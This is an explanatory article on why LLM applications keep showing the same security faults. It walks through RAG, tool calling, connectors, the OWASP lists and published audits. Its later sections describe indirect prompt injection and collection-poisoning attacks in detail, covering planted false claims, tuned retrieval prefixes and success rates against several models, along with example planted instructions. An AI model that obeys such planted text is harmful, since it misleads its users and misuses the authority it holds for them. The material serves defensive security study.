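# Why LLM applications built from retrieval, tool calls, connectors and shared vector stores keep producing the same security findings

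## How an LLM application assembles documents, tools and accounts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. On its own, it can draw only on its training and what a user types. Companies that want to use one for work therefore add ordinary software that searches documents, queries databases and accesses accounts on other services. The model and this software together form an LLM application. Most LLM applications in use have the same few parts: a document search, the database behind it, a set of functions the model can call, and links to outside services such as email.

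Security testers keep reporting the same findings in these applications, even where the development teams share no code. A finding is a weakness recorded in a security test, audit, published advisory or incident report. The explanation starts with what each part does and in what order.

### One request to a sales assistant

In an imaginary example, a software vendor sells a sales assistant to two hundred client firms and serves them all from one running system. Each firm is a tenant, meaning one customer or business unit among several on the same system. A saleswoman at one tenant, a maker of laboratory freezers, asks the assistant what discount she can offer the university hospital on its renewal and when anyone last spoke to them. The firm's pricing policy covers the discount, and the date is in its customer database.

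Long before she typed, the firm had uploaded its price lists, policies, old proposals and some customer correspondence, and the vendor's software had cut them into chunks, the passages that the system stores and retrieves. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hosts a service that does this. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, each chunk is 800 tokens long by default and overlaps the next by 400. A policy of 2,000 tokens becomes four chunks, and everything except its first and last 400 tokens is stored twice.

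A second, smaller model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Chunks with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An older file-search tool from OpenAI used 256 numbers per chunk by default. The embeddings go into a vector store, a database that returns those nearest to a query.

When the saleswoman's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question q and a chunk d,

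cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

which reaches 1 when both lists of numbers point in the same direction. Shared words matter little. In an example from OpenAI, the query "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the lunar landing of July 1969 that has no keyword in common with it. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 28%, although it shares more words with the query than the other candidates do.

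For the saleswoman, the nearest chunks might be the discount section of the pricing policy, a proposal to the same hospital from two years ago, and a customer's email that somebody filed with the correspondence. OpenAI's search returns at most ten results unless the developer changes the limit, or about 8,000 tokens if each result is one full chunk. The formula has no term for who is asking or which firm owns the chunk. Developers have to add a separate step, called retrieval gating, to check the user's permission for each document or store before anything reaches the model.

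The vendor's application now builds the context, the single sequence of text that the model reads before it answers. The context includes the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the saleswoman's question and the chunks. Searching a document collection and adding the best matches to the model's context is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides RAG into six stages, from the raw source through indexing, retrieval, context assembly and generation to the delivered response. A developer doesn't have to write all of them. With OpenAI's hosted file search, for example, OpenAI runs the search and the developer writes no code for it.

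The pricing policy settles the discount, but the date of the last conversation is in a database, and a model cannot open a database. It can output a tool call, a structured request that the application's code carries out. Here the request consists of a function's name, say "find_contacts", and one argument, the name of the hospital. The function-calling guide from OpenAI breaks the exchange into five steps:

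1. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model returns an answer or another tool call.

The loop can go round many times. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, a paper from the software company Red Hat on systems with many tenants, write a complete run as

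i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ

where each i is a pass through the model, each φ a tool call and each r a response. The symbol ∅ marks the final pass, which calls no tool. Because the application adds every tool result to the context, text that enters on the first pass can still influence the arguments of a tool call on the fifth. Developers decide how much the model fills in: OpenAI advises them to have code supply any value it already knows, such as an order number.

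The function "find_contacts" has to reach a customer-database product that the freezer firm rents from another company. It does this through a connector, a component that gives the application standing access to another service. The connector presents an access token, a credential that lets software act in an account without its password, within a set scope. The database product issued the token after someone at the freezer firm logged in and agreed to the access. The vendor has to keep the token somewhere. OpenAI, for instance, does not store the tokens that applications pass to its connectors, so an application must send the token again with each request. The scope determines which tools work. OpenAI's Google Drive connector can search and download files with a read-only scope, while its Gmail connector needs a scope named "modify" even to search messages.

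How much access the token gives depends on who granted it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that a user's permissions on the outside service determine what Claude can reach through a connector. On its plans for organisations, each person normally logs in separately, but an owner can instead authorise a connector once so that the whole team gets access at first login. In the imaginary sales assistant, the vendor holds one token per client firm, granted by an administrator there. The vendor has also turned off the approval step for lookups. OpenAI, for example, asks for approval by default before any data goes to a connector, but developers can skip this step to save time.

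The database returns a record of a phone call on 3 November, with a colleague's notes. The application adds the record to the context and runs the model again, and this time the output is an answer. The answer is usually text with symbols marking headings, links and images, which the vendor's web page formats for display in the saleswoman's browser. If the answer contains the address of an image, the browser normally fetches the image from that address without the saleswoman clicking anything.

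This one reply combines text and authority from different people, mostly through code and services that all two hundred firms use.

| Step | Who supplied the text | Whose authority the step uses | What the tenants share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding the question | The saleswoman | The vendor's account with the model provider | The embedding model |
| Searching the vector store | The authors of the stored documents, including outsiders whose emails the firm filed | The vendor's own login to the store, which opens every tenant's chunks | The vector store |
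| Building the context | The vendor, the saleswoman, the documents' authors and the authors of the tool descriptions | The vendor's application | The application code and the libraries under it |
| Requesting a tool call | The model, from everything in the context | None until the application acts on the request | The model |
| Running the connector | Colleagues and customers whose words are in the database | The freezer firm's administrator, through the stored token | The connector code and the storage for tokens |
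| Rendering the answer | The model | The saleswoman's logged-in browser session | The web page's code |

The third column has little to do with the saleswoman's own permissions. She may have no right to see another sales team's accounts, but the administrator's token can read them, and the vendor's login to the vector store covers data from well beyond her firm.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, software converts the entire context into a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025) published the format for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. A worked example about the weather in San Francisco begins with system text that contains the date, followed by the developer's instructions and tool descriptions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the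 weather data that came back. Only special marker tokens separate the messages, showing where each one starts and stops and which role it has. Each model's training determines which markers it uses. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how role labels affect models, documents that other model families use different markers for the same roles.

When instructions from different roles conflict, a gpt-oss model should prioritize system text, then the developer, the user, its own earlier output and finally the tools. The model follows this order only as a learned tendency. No separate mechanism checks an instruction's source and blocks the instruction if that source ranks too low.

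Databases can enforce a boundary between commands and data. A developer can send a command and its values separately, and the database engine will never run the values as commands. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions, or marking some passages as data, can make it less likely to confuse the two, but in his view these methods try to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

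The role labels also depend on the application using them correctly. If the vendor's code pastes retrieved chunks into the same message as the question, the customer's old email carries the saleswoman's label. Tool descriptions can rank higher than anything she types, because OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message. The vendor may not have written all of these descriptions, because an application that uses a remote server's tools gets the list of tools from that server.

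An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material the model will read, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. Whoever wrote the filed email could attempt one without access to the assistant. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the example, the assistant has an administrator's token and the email's author has no access at all. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone who has no right to it.

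### Why developers build it this way

The single context also makes the assistant useful. The model can use the hospital's phone record and the discount policy together to write one sensible reply because both are in the same context.

Retrieval also keeps answers current. Retraining a model for each new price list would be slow and expensive. With RAG, the freezer firm replaces a file and later answers draw on the new prices, although OpenAI notes that search results may include a removed file's content for a short time. Xu and colleagues list other benefits, including better factual accuracy and answers that a reader can trace to a source.

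Vendors share infrastructure between clients mainly to save money. A vendor could run a separate vector store, model endpoint and set of tools for every client, but Arceo and Narsing observe that its infrastructure would then grow with the number of tenants rather than with usage. If each of N tenants has its own endpoints for M models, the vendor needs N × M endpoints, while a shared layer needs only M. For 200 firms and three models, that is 600 endpoints instead of three. Arceo and Narsing consider a shared model safe provided only authorised documents enter the context, because they assume the model may leak anything it receives.

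*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier period in which every model provider needed a custom connector for every data source. Five providers and forty sources required 200 pieces of code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications now use to connect to servers offering tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single replacement for the fragmented integrations. If each provider and source implements the standard once, the same five providers and forty sources need only 45 pieces of code. OpenAI is deprecating its built-in connectors for models released after 1 September 2026 and directs developers to MCP servers instead.

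An MCP application, called the host, runs multiple clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, while a server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. This separation does not extend to the context, where the host combines the servers' results. Since a revision in July 2026, every request has been self-contained, so any running copy of a server can handle it, which makes a shared service easier to scale.

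Developers seldom write the protocol code themselves. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the libraries for building clients and servers, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports fourfold growth over the year. Downloads overstate the number of applications because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Even so, the vendor of the sales assistant probably runs much the same connector code as its competitors.

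## What security testers report again and again

The evidence that findings recur comes from one company's internal tests, a ranking that practitioners vote on, a close audit of a single chatbot, and advisories that open-source developers publish about their own code. Nobody has tested a random sample of LLM applications, but these sources have different gaps, so a fault that turns up in several of them is probably common.

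### Dozens of applications at one company

A red team attacks systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before anyone else does. The AI red team at the chip maker NVIDIA has assessed dozens of applications and ranks three findings as the most significant:

1. The application runs code that the model wrote, without isolating it from the rest of the system. An attacker who can influence the model's output may then be able to run commands on the server.
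2. Permissions on the retrieval data are too loose. Some users can read documents they have no right to see, and outsiders can add text that the model will later read.
3. The application displays links and images from the model's answer as live content, through which private data can reach an attacker's server.

Developers often start by running model-written code just to draw charts, then extend the same mechanism to calculations, database queries or data analysis. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described the problem with live content in mid-2023, and the red team still finds it.

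*Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a conference talk about the same team's work, gives a longer list of faults from deployed systems. Besides these three, the team found tools that passed web addresses or database commands from the model straight to other systems, and logs that stored private conversations insecurely. In one of the talk's examples, an employee uses a RAG application to summarise notes on job candidates, and the model service's log keeps long excerpts of the notes. In another, a filter blocks any mention of a secret project, so a user can confirm the project's name by trying different names until the assistant refuses to discuss one.

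NVIDIA doesn't say how often it found each fault, and it ranks them by both how common they are and how much damage they can do. The sample is limited to applications that came to one company's testers. Harang acknowledges that his examples over-represent RAG because the team sees so much of it. The article and the talk draw on the same team's experience, so neither independently confirms the other. Still, dozens of applications is a large number for hands-on testing, and the testers kept finding the same few faults.

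### The OWASP lists of 2025 and 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes rankings of security risks, including a Top 10 for LLM applications. It compiled the 2025 edition from practitioners' brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback (OWASP, 2024), so an entry can reflect demand for advice as much as recorded harm. For example, OWASP added *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* in response to members' requests for guidance on securing RAG. The entry covers, among other risks, tenants of a shared vector database receiving one another's data.

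All ten categories in the OWASP LLM Top 10 returned in the 2026 edition, one under a new name. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, which sells security-testing software, shows how each category moved.

| Category in 2026 | What it covers | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
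| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the model needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from third parties | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Manipulated training data or embeddings | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or stops the service | 10 | 6 |
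| Misinformation | False output that looks credible | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Disclosure of instructions, tool descriptions and other text hidden from the user | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in how an application creates, stores or retrieves embeddings | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Model output that code passes on without adequate checks | 5 | 10 |

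The new name reflects a wider scope, since the old one referred only to developers' standing instructions.

OWASP used incident records for the first time in 2026. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, calls this a test of the community's expertise against thousands of real-world incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company that interviewed him, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort. OWASP then gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Its leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they did want an entry to move if the vote and the incident data differed widely.

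The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, though it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the same argument could explain away a low count for any risk that experts fear. The way people record incidents may also matter. If planted text makes an assistant leak a customer list, the public record may describe only the leak. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. The vote and the incidents broadly agreed on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

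NVIDIA's testers would probably order the OWASP list differently. Running model-written code and displaying live content both fit under improper output handling, which dropped from fifth place to last. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent, and notes that the category now explicitly includes software that automatically fetches images or other resources named in a model's answer. A low rank on this list is therefore poor evidence that a fault is rare. The return of all ten categories is also only modest evidence that the same faults recur, because OWASP was revising an existing list and still bases most of the ranking on opinion.

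### The audit of Ask Astro

In July 2024, the security consultancy Trail of Bits published *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*. Ask Astro is an open-source RAG chatbot that answers technical questions about Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs. Its developers meant it as an example for others to learn from, and its design follows a reference architecture from the venture-capital firm a16z. Trail of Bits considered the code high quality but still reported four findings.

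| Finding | Severity | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Text stays in the vector store after its author deletes the original | High | No process for passing on deletions |
| A commenter can forge whole discussion threads | Low | Two bugs in the code that prepares GitHub discussions |
| A crafted question can reach documents in another collection | Medium | A bug in the client library for Weaviate, the vector database |
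| A user can make the model produce excessive output while it rewords a question | Low | Prompt injection |

Exploiting the most severe flaw required no skill with language models. An attacker could post a false discussion on a community forum shortly before Ask Astro collected its documents, then delete it. Moderators might never see the discussion, but the chatbot would keep using it. Except for poorly rated answers on one site, Ask Astro treated community comments as no less authoritative than the official documentation.

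The forged threads had two causes. A clean-up routine deleted more text than its developers intended, so a commenter could hide all earlier comments. The code also pasted each discussion's title, author and comments into a plain-text template, so a comment that imitated the template could look like a separate thread by an official author. Ask Astro then joined the retrieved documents into one block of unstructured text for the model, and Trail of Bits saw no robust way to keep the documents separate. The developers have since fixed the problem in their processing of GitHub discussions.

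The Weaviate bug was conventional. The client library failed to neutralise certain combinations of punctuation, so part of a user's input could become part of the database query. Every version 3 release of the library had the bug. It could expose private documents only where a public chatbot and a private one shared database infrastructure. A later change to the library removed the bug.

Prompt injection, first on OWASP's list, did little damage in Ask Astro. The application used a model to reword each question before searching, and a user could manipulate this step to run up costs. But the reworded questions only guided the search, so this attack could not produce a false answer. The severity of an injection depends heavily on what the application does with the model's output.

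A single audit cannot show how common its findings are, but Trail of Bits expected many RAG developers to start from Ask Astro or a similar design and so run into the same problems.

### Fifty advisories from open-source projects

*Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, 2025) covers 89 popular open-source LLM applications on GitHub and three inference frameworks, the software that runs a model on a developer's own hardware. Up to June 2025, these projects had published 50 security advisories, 21 for applications and 29 for frameworks.

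The application advisories describe faults that web developers have known about for many years. The largest group, with six advisories, concerns server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. (A separate count by root cause gives five.) Another five concern stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a website and it runs in other users' browsers. Three involve inadequate login or permission checks, and in two more, a user could reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request.

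The frameworks had a different mix of faults. Ten of their advisories described ways to crash or overload the software, and seven described ways to run an attacker's code. Many of these faults came from memory errors or from loading untrusted data unsafely.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classed only three of the application advisories as specific to LLMs, because those three exposed users' chats or model credentials. All three had conventional causes, such as a missing check on who was making the request. The study's tally of root causes for applications does not include prompt injection, although three advisories had no recorded cause.

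That absence is hard to interpret. An advisory exists because somebody looked for a fault, confirmed it and chose to publish it. It usually lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the fault, but a model's tendency to follow planted text has no such fix. The 21 advisories come from ten of the 89 applications. The other 79 may be safer, or nobody may have examined them closely. The study does not cover commercial products, which include most assistants like the one in the freezer firm example.

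### Two explanations

One explanation is that models cannot separate instructions from data. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds this view, and Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, made the same argument to ReversingLabs. Wilson recalled that when OWASP's list began, prompt injection seemed similar to SQL injection, an attack on database commands. Careful developers can largely prevent SQL injection, but he now considers prompt injection unavoidable. If these three are right, unrelated teams produce the same findings because they all build on models with this weakness, and better programming around the model can only limit the damage.

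The rival explanation is that these are ordinary software faults in a new field where developers are rushing. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues come closest to this view, concluding that LLM software amplifies old classes of vulnerability but introduces no entirely new one. They associate the web faults with projects that add LLM features quickly and without rigorous checks. They make a partial exception for inference frameworks, which attackers can compromise in a new way, through a malicious model file. If they are right, the findings recur because developers keep skipping known precautions, and the faults should become rarer as the field matures.

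Harang accepts parts of both. He traces prompt injection to the lack of separation between control and data, but says of the faults he has seen that "the problems are the same, the attack surface is (somewhat) new".

Evidence about haste is mixed. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found no automated security checks in the release processes of the projects they studied. They estimate that application faults lasted 234 days on average before a fix, against about 40 days in earlier research on ordinary GitHub projects. But the average is sensitive to a few very old faults, and the median was 41 days. Where an advisory gave no starting version, they dated the fault from the project's first release, which can make the delay look longer. Repair can also be slow in established fields. They cite averages of about two years for the browser project Chromium and seven for OpenSSL, a long-established encryption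 library.

A more direct test is to ask which findings would remain if only the model or only the surrounding code improved. Suppose a RAG application shows an employee a confidential file because it failed to check permissions. The employee asked an honest question, and nobody planted any instructions. A model that never confused instructions with data would still reveal the file, so this finding supports the explanation based on ordinary software faults.

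In an assistant that summarises email, by contrast, planted text can change the summary even when the code works as its developers intended, because a mailbox has to accept messages from strangers. NVIDIA's red team acknowledges that restricting who can add text is difficult here, because doing so would interfere with the assistant's purpose. This finding supports the case for a weakness in the model.

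Other findings depend on both the model and the application. Planted text can cause an application to run malicious code or send private data through an image request only if the model follows the text and the application acts on the model's output without safeguards. Developers can fix the application's part now by isolating the code or limiting which sites may supply images, even if the model still follows planted text.

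## Retrieved documents that carry instructions

If a chunk of the customer's email in the freezer firm's collection ranks high enough in the search for the saleswoman's question, the model receives the customer's words along with hers. Anyone who can add text to a searched collection can get text to the model this way.

An attacker could plant an instruction in a document, such as an order to recommend a rival's freezers. This is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker could also plant a false claim, such as "university hospitals get 40% off at renewal", which the model may repeat as company policy. Collection poisoning means planting either kind of text so that a later search returns it.

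### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the problem a mathematical form that later studies build on. The attacker picks M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a wrong answer Rᵢ for each. D is the existing collection, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the search returns from the two combined. The attacker chooses Γ to maximise

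(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it does not. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer.

A planted text works only if it ranks among the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition) and the model gives the attacker's answer with that text in its context (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues wrote each planted text in two parts, one to resemble the question and one to make the false claim.

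The main test used a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia and 100 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of search queries. The attacker planted five texts per question, and each search returned five results. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker did not need to read the existing texts or have access to the search model or PaLM 2.

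Comparison attacks that met only one condition almost always failed. When the planted text only repeated the question, the search always returned it, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time because the text contained no answer. Another attack used strings of characters tuned to steer the model, but the search never returned them, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time.

A later experiment on a coding assistant measured the two conditions separately. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) used a collection of 12,053 genuine items and 85 planted ones, and tried 50 programming tasks that the attacker had not prepared for. Planted items reached the context in 8 of the 50 cases and succeeded in 6 of those 8:

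8/50 × 6/8 = 6/50 = 12%

The low overall rate came almost entirely from the search. Once the model had read a planted item, it usually followed it.

### Reaching the top results

Most planted instructions would never reach a model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, adding one planted instruction for each question. Without further tuning, the instruction never appeared in the top five results for an ordinary question. A general command to ignore other sources has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so their embeddings are far apart. False claims are easier to retrieve because they are already on topic. In the PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions, false claims succeeded 69% of the time even without added text to help them get retrieved.

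Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix, which they tuned to bring the planted text closer to one chosen question. With the prefix, the search returned the planted text nearly every time in most collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. Tuning the prefix with a commercial embedding service cost as little as 21 cents per question.

The size of the collection made no visible difference. The competition did. If p is the planted chunk and dₖ is the k-th nearest genuine chunk, p enters the top k when

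cos(q, p) > cos(q, dₖ)

In MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of about 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. So a question that many good documents answer is harder to attack than one the collection barely covers. At the freezer firm, a document offering a false discount would have to outrank the pricing policy and several old proposals, while one with a false statement about a rarely mentioned accessory might have no relevant documents to outrank.

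Small collections can be very vulnerable to poisoning. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a rule base in which one planted rule made up 1.6% of the total, which implies about sixty rules. The search returned poisoned text for about 85% of prompts.

The attacker also benefits from knowing which embedding model the target uses. When Chang and colleagues tuned the prefix on a small open model from the Qwen family, it worked on OpenAI's embeddings only 10% of the time. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's embeddings transferred better, averaging 74% across the models tested. If many applications use the same embedding service, an attacker has a good chance of guessing which one a target uses.

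### Search stages that weaken the attack

The 2024 experiments passed search results straight to the model. Many working systems first run the results through a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each result together and reorders the list. This is slower than comparing embeddings, but better at detecting passages that resemble the question without sensibly answering it.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a reranker on ordinary documents only. They also attached the question to every candidate, so containing the question gave a planted text no advantage. With Llama3-8B, a small open model, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of planted instructions from 67.2% to 2.4%. The rate for plain false claims fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%, probably because a well-written false answer looks much like a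 true one. The reranker also raised accuracy on the unpoisoned collection by four points, which gives developers a reason to add one apart from security.

Chunking can weaken the attack further by splitting a planted document. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) combined chunking with reranking and measured attack success rates on Natural Questions for several models. They then built an attack that accounts for both stages.

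| Model | PoisonedRAG, search only | PoisonedRAG, with chunking and reranking | Adapted attack, with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87% | 12% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 12% | 94% |

The adapted attacker had open models of the same type as the target's search components, but not the target's own models. Four published defences lowered the attacker's success rate on GPT-4o to between 69% and 84%. Nie and colleagues used chunks of at most 512 characters, much shorter than OpenAI's default of 800 tokens. Longer chunks probably offer less protection, since a short planted text is less likely to be split between them.

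Adding keyword search gives a similar pattern. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tried 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 computer security questions and answers. Each attack needed two planted documents to appear together in the top five results. Embedding search alone returned both in 38% of cases. Blending the embedding score with a keyword score cut that figure to zero, but attacks optimised for both scores reached 20–44% in a smaller test.

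Thornton also tested 156,777 documents from a network-security vendor. Attacks built for other collections never worked there, while attacks built with the vendor's embedding model always ranked first or second in the search results. The test had only three scenarios, but its results are consistent with the larger studies. Ordinary search improvements stop attacks prepared for a simpler system, but an attacker who knows or guesses which components are in use can often succeed again.

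Nearly all these experiments assume the attacker knows the question in advance. Xu and colleagues found this assumption in 33 of the 64 attack papers they surveyed. Real users vary their wording, but that alone offers little protection. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, rephrasing the questions reduced the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%.

### What newer models do with planted text

The 2024 attack PoisonedRAG still works on newer models when the search returns the attacker's text. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) measured an 83% success rate for it on gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025.

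Thornton tested the generation condition alone by putting planted documents directly into the context of five models. GPT-5.3 passed on the attacker's instructions in 7 of 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 14 of 15. He attributes the difference to safety training. But his planted documents gave dangerous advice, such as how to get around a login, which safety training teaches models to refuse. A false discount contains nothing of that kind, so safety training may protect an assistant like the freezer firm's less than these results suggest.

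*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes five cases of poisoned retrieval or stored knowledge. The attack succeeded in four of them with GPT-5.5 and in two with Claude Opus 4.6. Five cases are too few to rank the models, but all nine systems in the test failed at least twice.

More capable models do not necessarily resist these attacks better. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spread false evidence across several documents that supported one another. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% on the much smaller Llama-2-7B, apparently because the smaller model often failed to connect the documents. Chang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to control with planted commands.

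*SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search several times, argues that every extra search is another chance to retrieve planted text. But such an agent can also compare sources and drop a document that doesn't fit. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 52–72% of the time against a multi-step agent on three question sets, compared with 91–99% against the simpler system. *KidnapRAG* (2026) also finds that agents resist existing attacks better, but describes a new attack that uses a series of documents to steer the agent from one search to the next.

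*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 450 runs, that tested whether agents from the Claude, Codex and Gemini product lines would accept false scientific data. Planted datasets fully misled the agents in about half the runs and partly misled them in another tenth. Agents retrieved the planted data in 91% of runs, and a prompt asking them to be more critical reduced this to 77%. The attack's success depended partly on whether agents retrieved the data, rather than on whether they recognised it as false.

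### Why outsiders can write to the collection

Many of the most useful documents come from outside the organisation. A company accepts email from strangers because some of them may become customers. Its support desk has to accept tickets, and its shared drive may contain files from suppliers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews and support tickets among the legitimate channels an attacker can use. One document planted this way can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

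Applications that search the web have even less control over the documents they retrieve. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than the handful their attack requires. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark built around user-written web content because RAG systems increasingly rely on it. The paper's suggested protections include cleaning up page formatting and unusual characters, which can conceal text from human readers, but this doesn't remove false claims in visible text.

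NVIDIA's red team warns that planted text can be so narrowly targeted that it becomes extremely difficult to detect. A poisoned email about one hospital's renewal would not affect anyone else's answers, so routine tests of the assistant would probably miss it.

Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools to use against AI agents. Researchers have studied the attack more than ways to protect the collection. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 cover attacks that begin with planted content, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers cover defences at that stage, such as recording where each document came from.

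### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor enters as their name, a visitor who enters SQL instead can change what the command does.

The usual remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and its values separately. The database works out the command's structure first, so each value can only fill the gap left for it.

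A language model has no parser to fix the structure of a request before documents are added to it. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the request and the hidden line in the same form. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

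The main counterargument is that training models and labelling outside text as data still make them less likely to follow planted instructions. David C himself cites Microsoft's finding that labelling data makes injection harder. Xu and colleagues describe related methods that train models to take a source's credibility into account.

For an attacker who can try repeatedly, however, lower odds may be good enough. If a model followed just 1% of planted instructions, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who got 100 of them into its context would succeed at least once with probability

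1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Training and labels are therefore better suited to an assistant that drafts text for a person to check than to one that can make payments. David C advises against using a language model in a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The comparison with SQL also leaves out the problem of false data. A parameterised query stops a visitor's text from becoming a command, but it doesn't stop the database from storing a false price. Similarly, a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still treat the email about a 40% discount as true. To reject it, the model would have to take into account that customers don't set the firm's prices, which requires reliable information about who wrote each document.

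### Limiting whose documents the assistant searches

An application can limit its search to documents written by certain people, before the model sees anything. NVIDIA suggests letting users choose between their own documents, their organisation's documents and all documents. It also suggests excluding outside email or keeping it as a separate source, and creating tightly controlled collections for subjects such as personnel policy. Each option would have some drawback for the saleswoman.

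| Search limited to | What it keeps out | What the saleswoman loses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents she wrote | Everyone else's text | The pricing policy and her colleagues' proposals |
| Documents written inside the firm | Customers' emails and files from suppliers | The hospital's own account of what it wants |
| Internal documents, with outside mail in a separate collection | Outside mail, unless she asks for it | Answers that draw on both in a single search |
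| An approved set of price lists and policies | Anything the set's owner has not approved | Recent changes that are still awaiting approval |

The approved set is the best choice for her question about the discount, because the answer should come from the pricing policy and the firm only has to keep a few documents up to date. But to find out why the hospital was unhappy last year, she needs the outside mail.

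These limits work only if the application records authorship correctly. A customer's email is in the saleswoman's mailbox, so a filter based on who owns a file would count it as hers. If a colleague pastes the email into a meeting note, the colleague becomes the recorded author of the customer's words. The forged discussion threads in Ask Astro relied on the same kind of false authorship.

Separate collections also lose much of their value if the application searches both and puts all the results into one context, because the outside mail can then influence how the model uses the internal documents. To avoid this, the application could handle the mail in a separate run and show the saleswoman two answers, leaving her to combine them.

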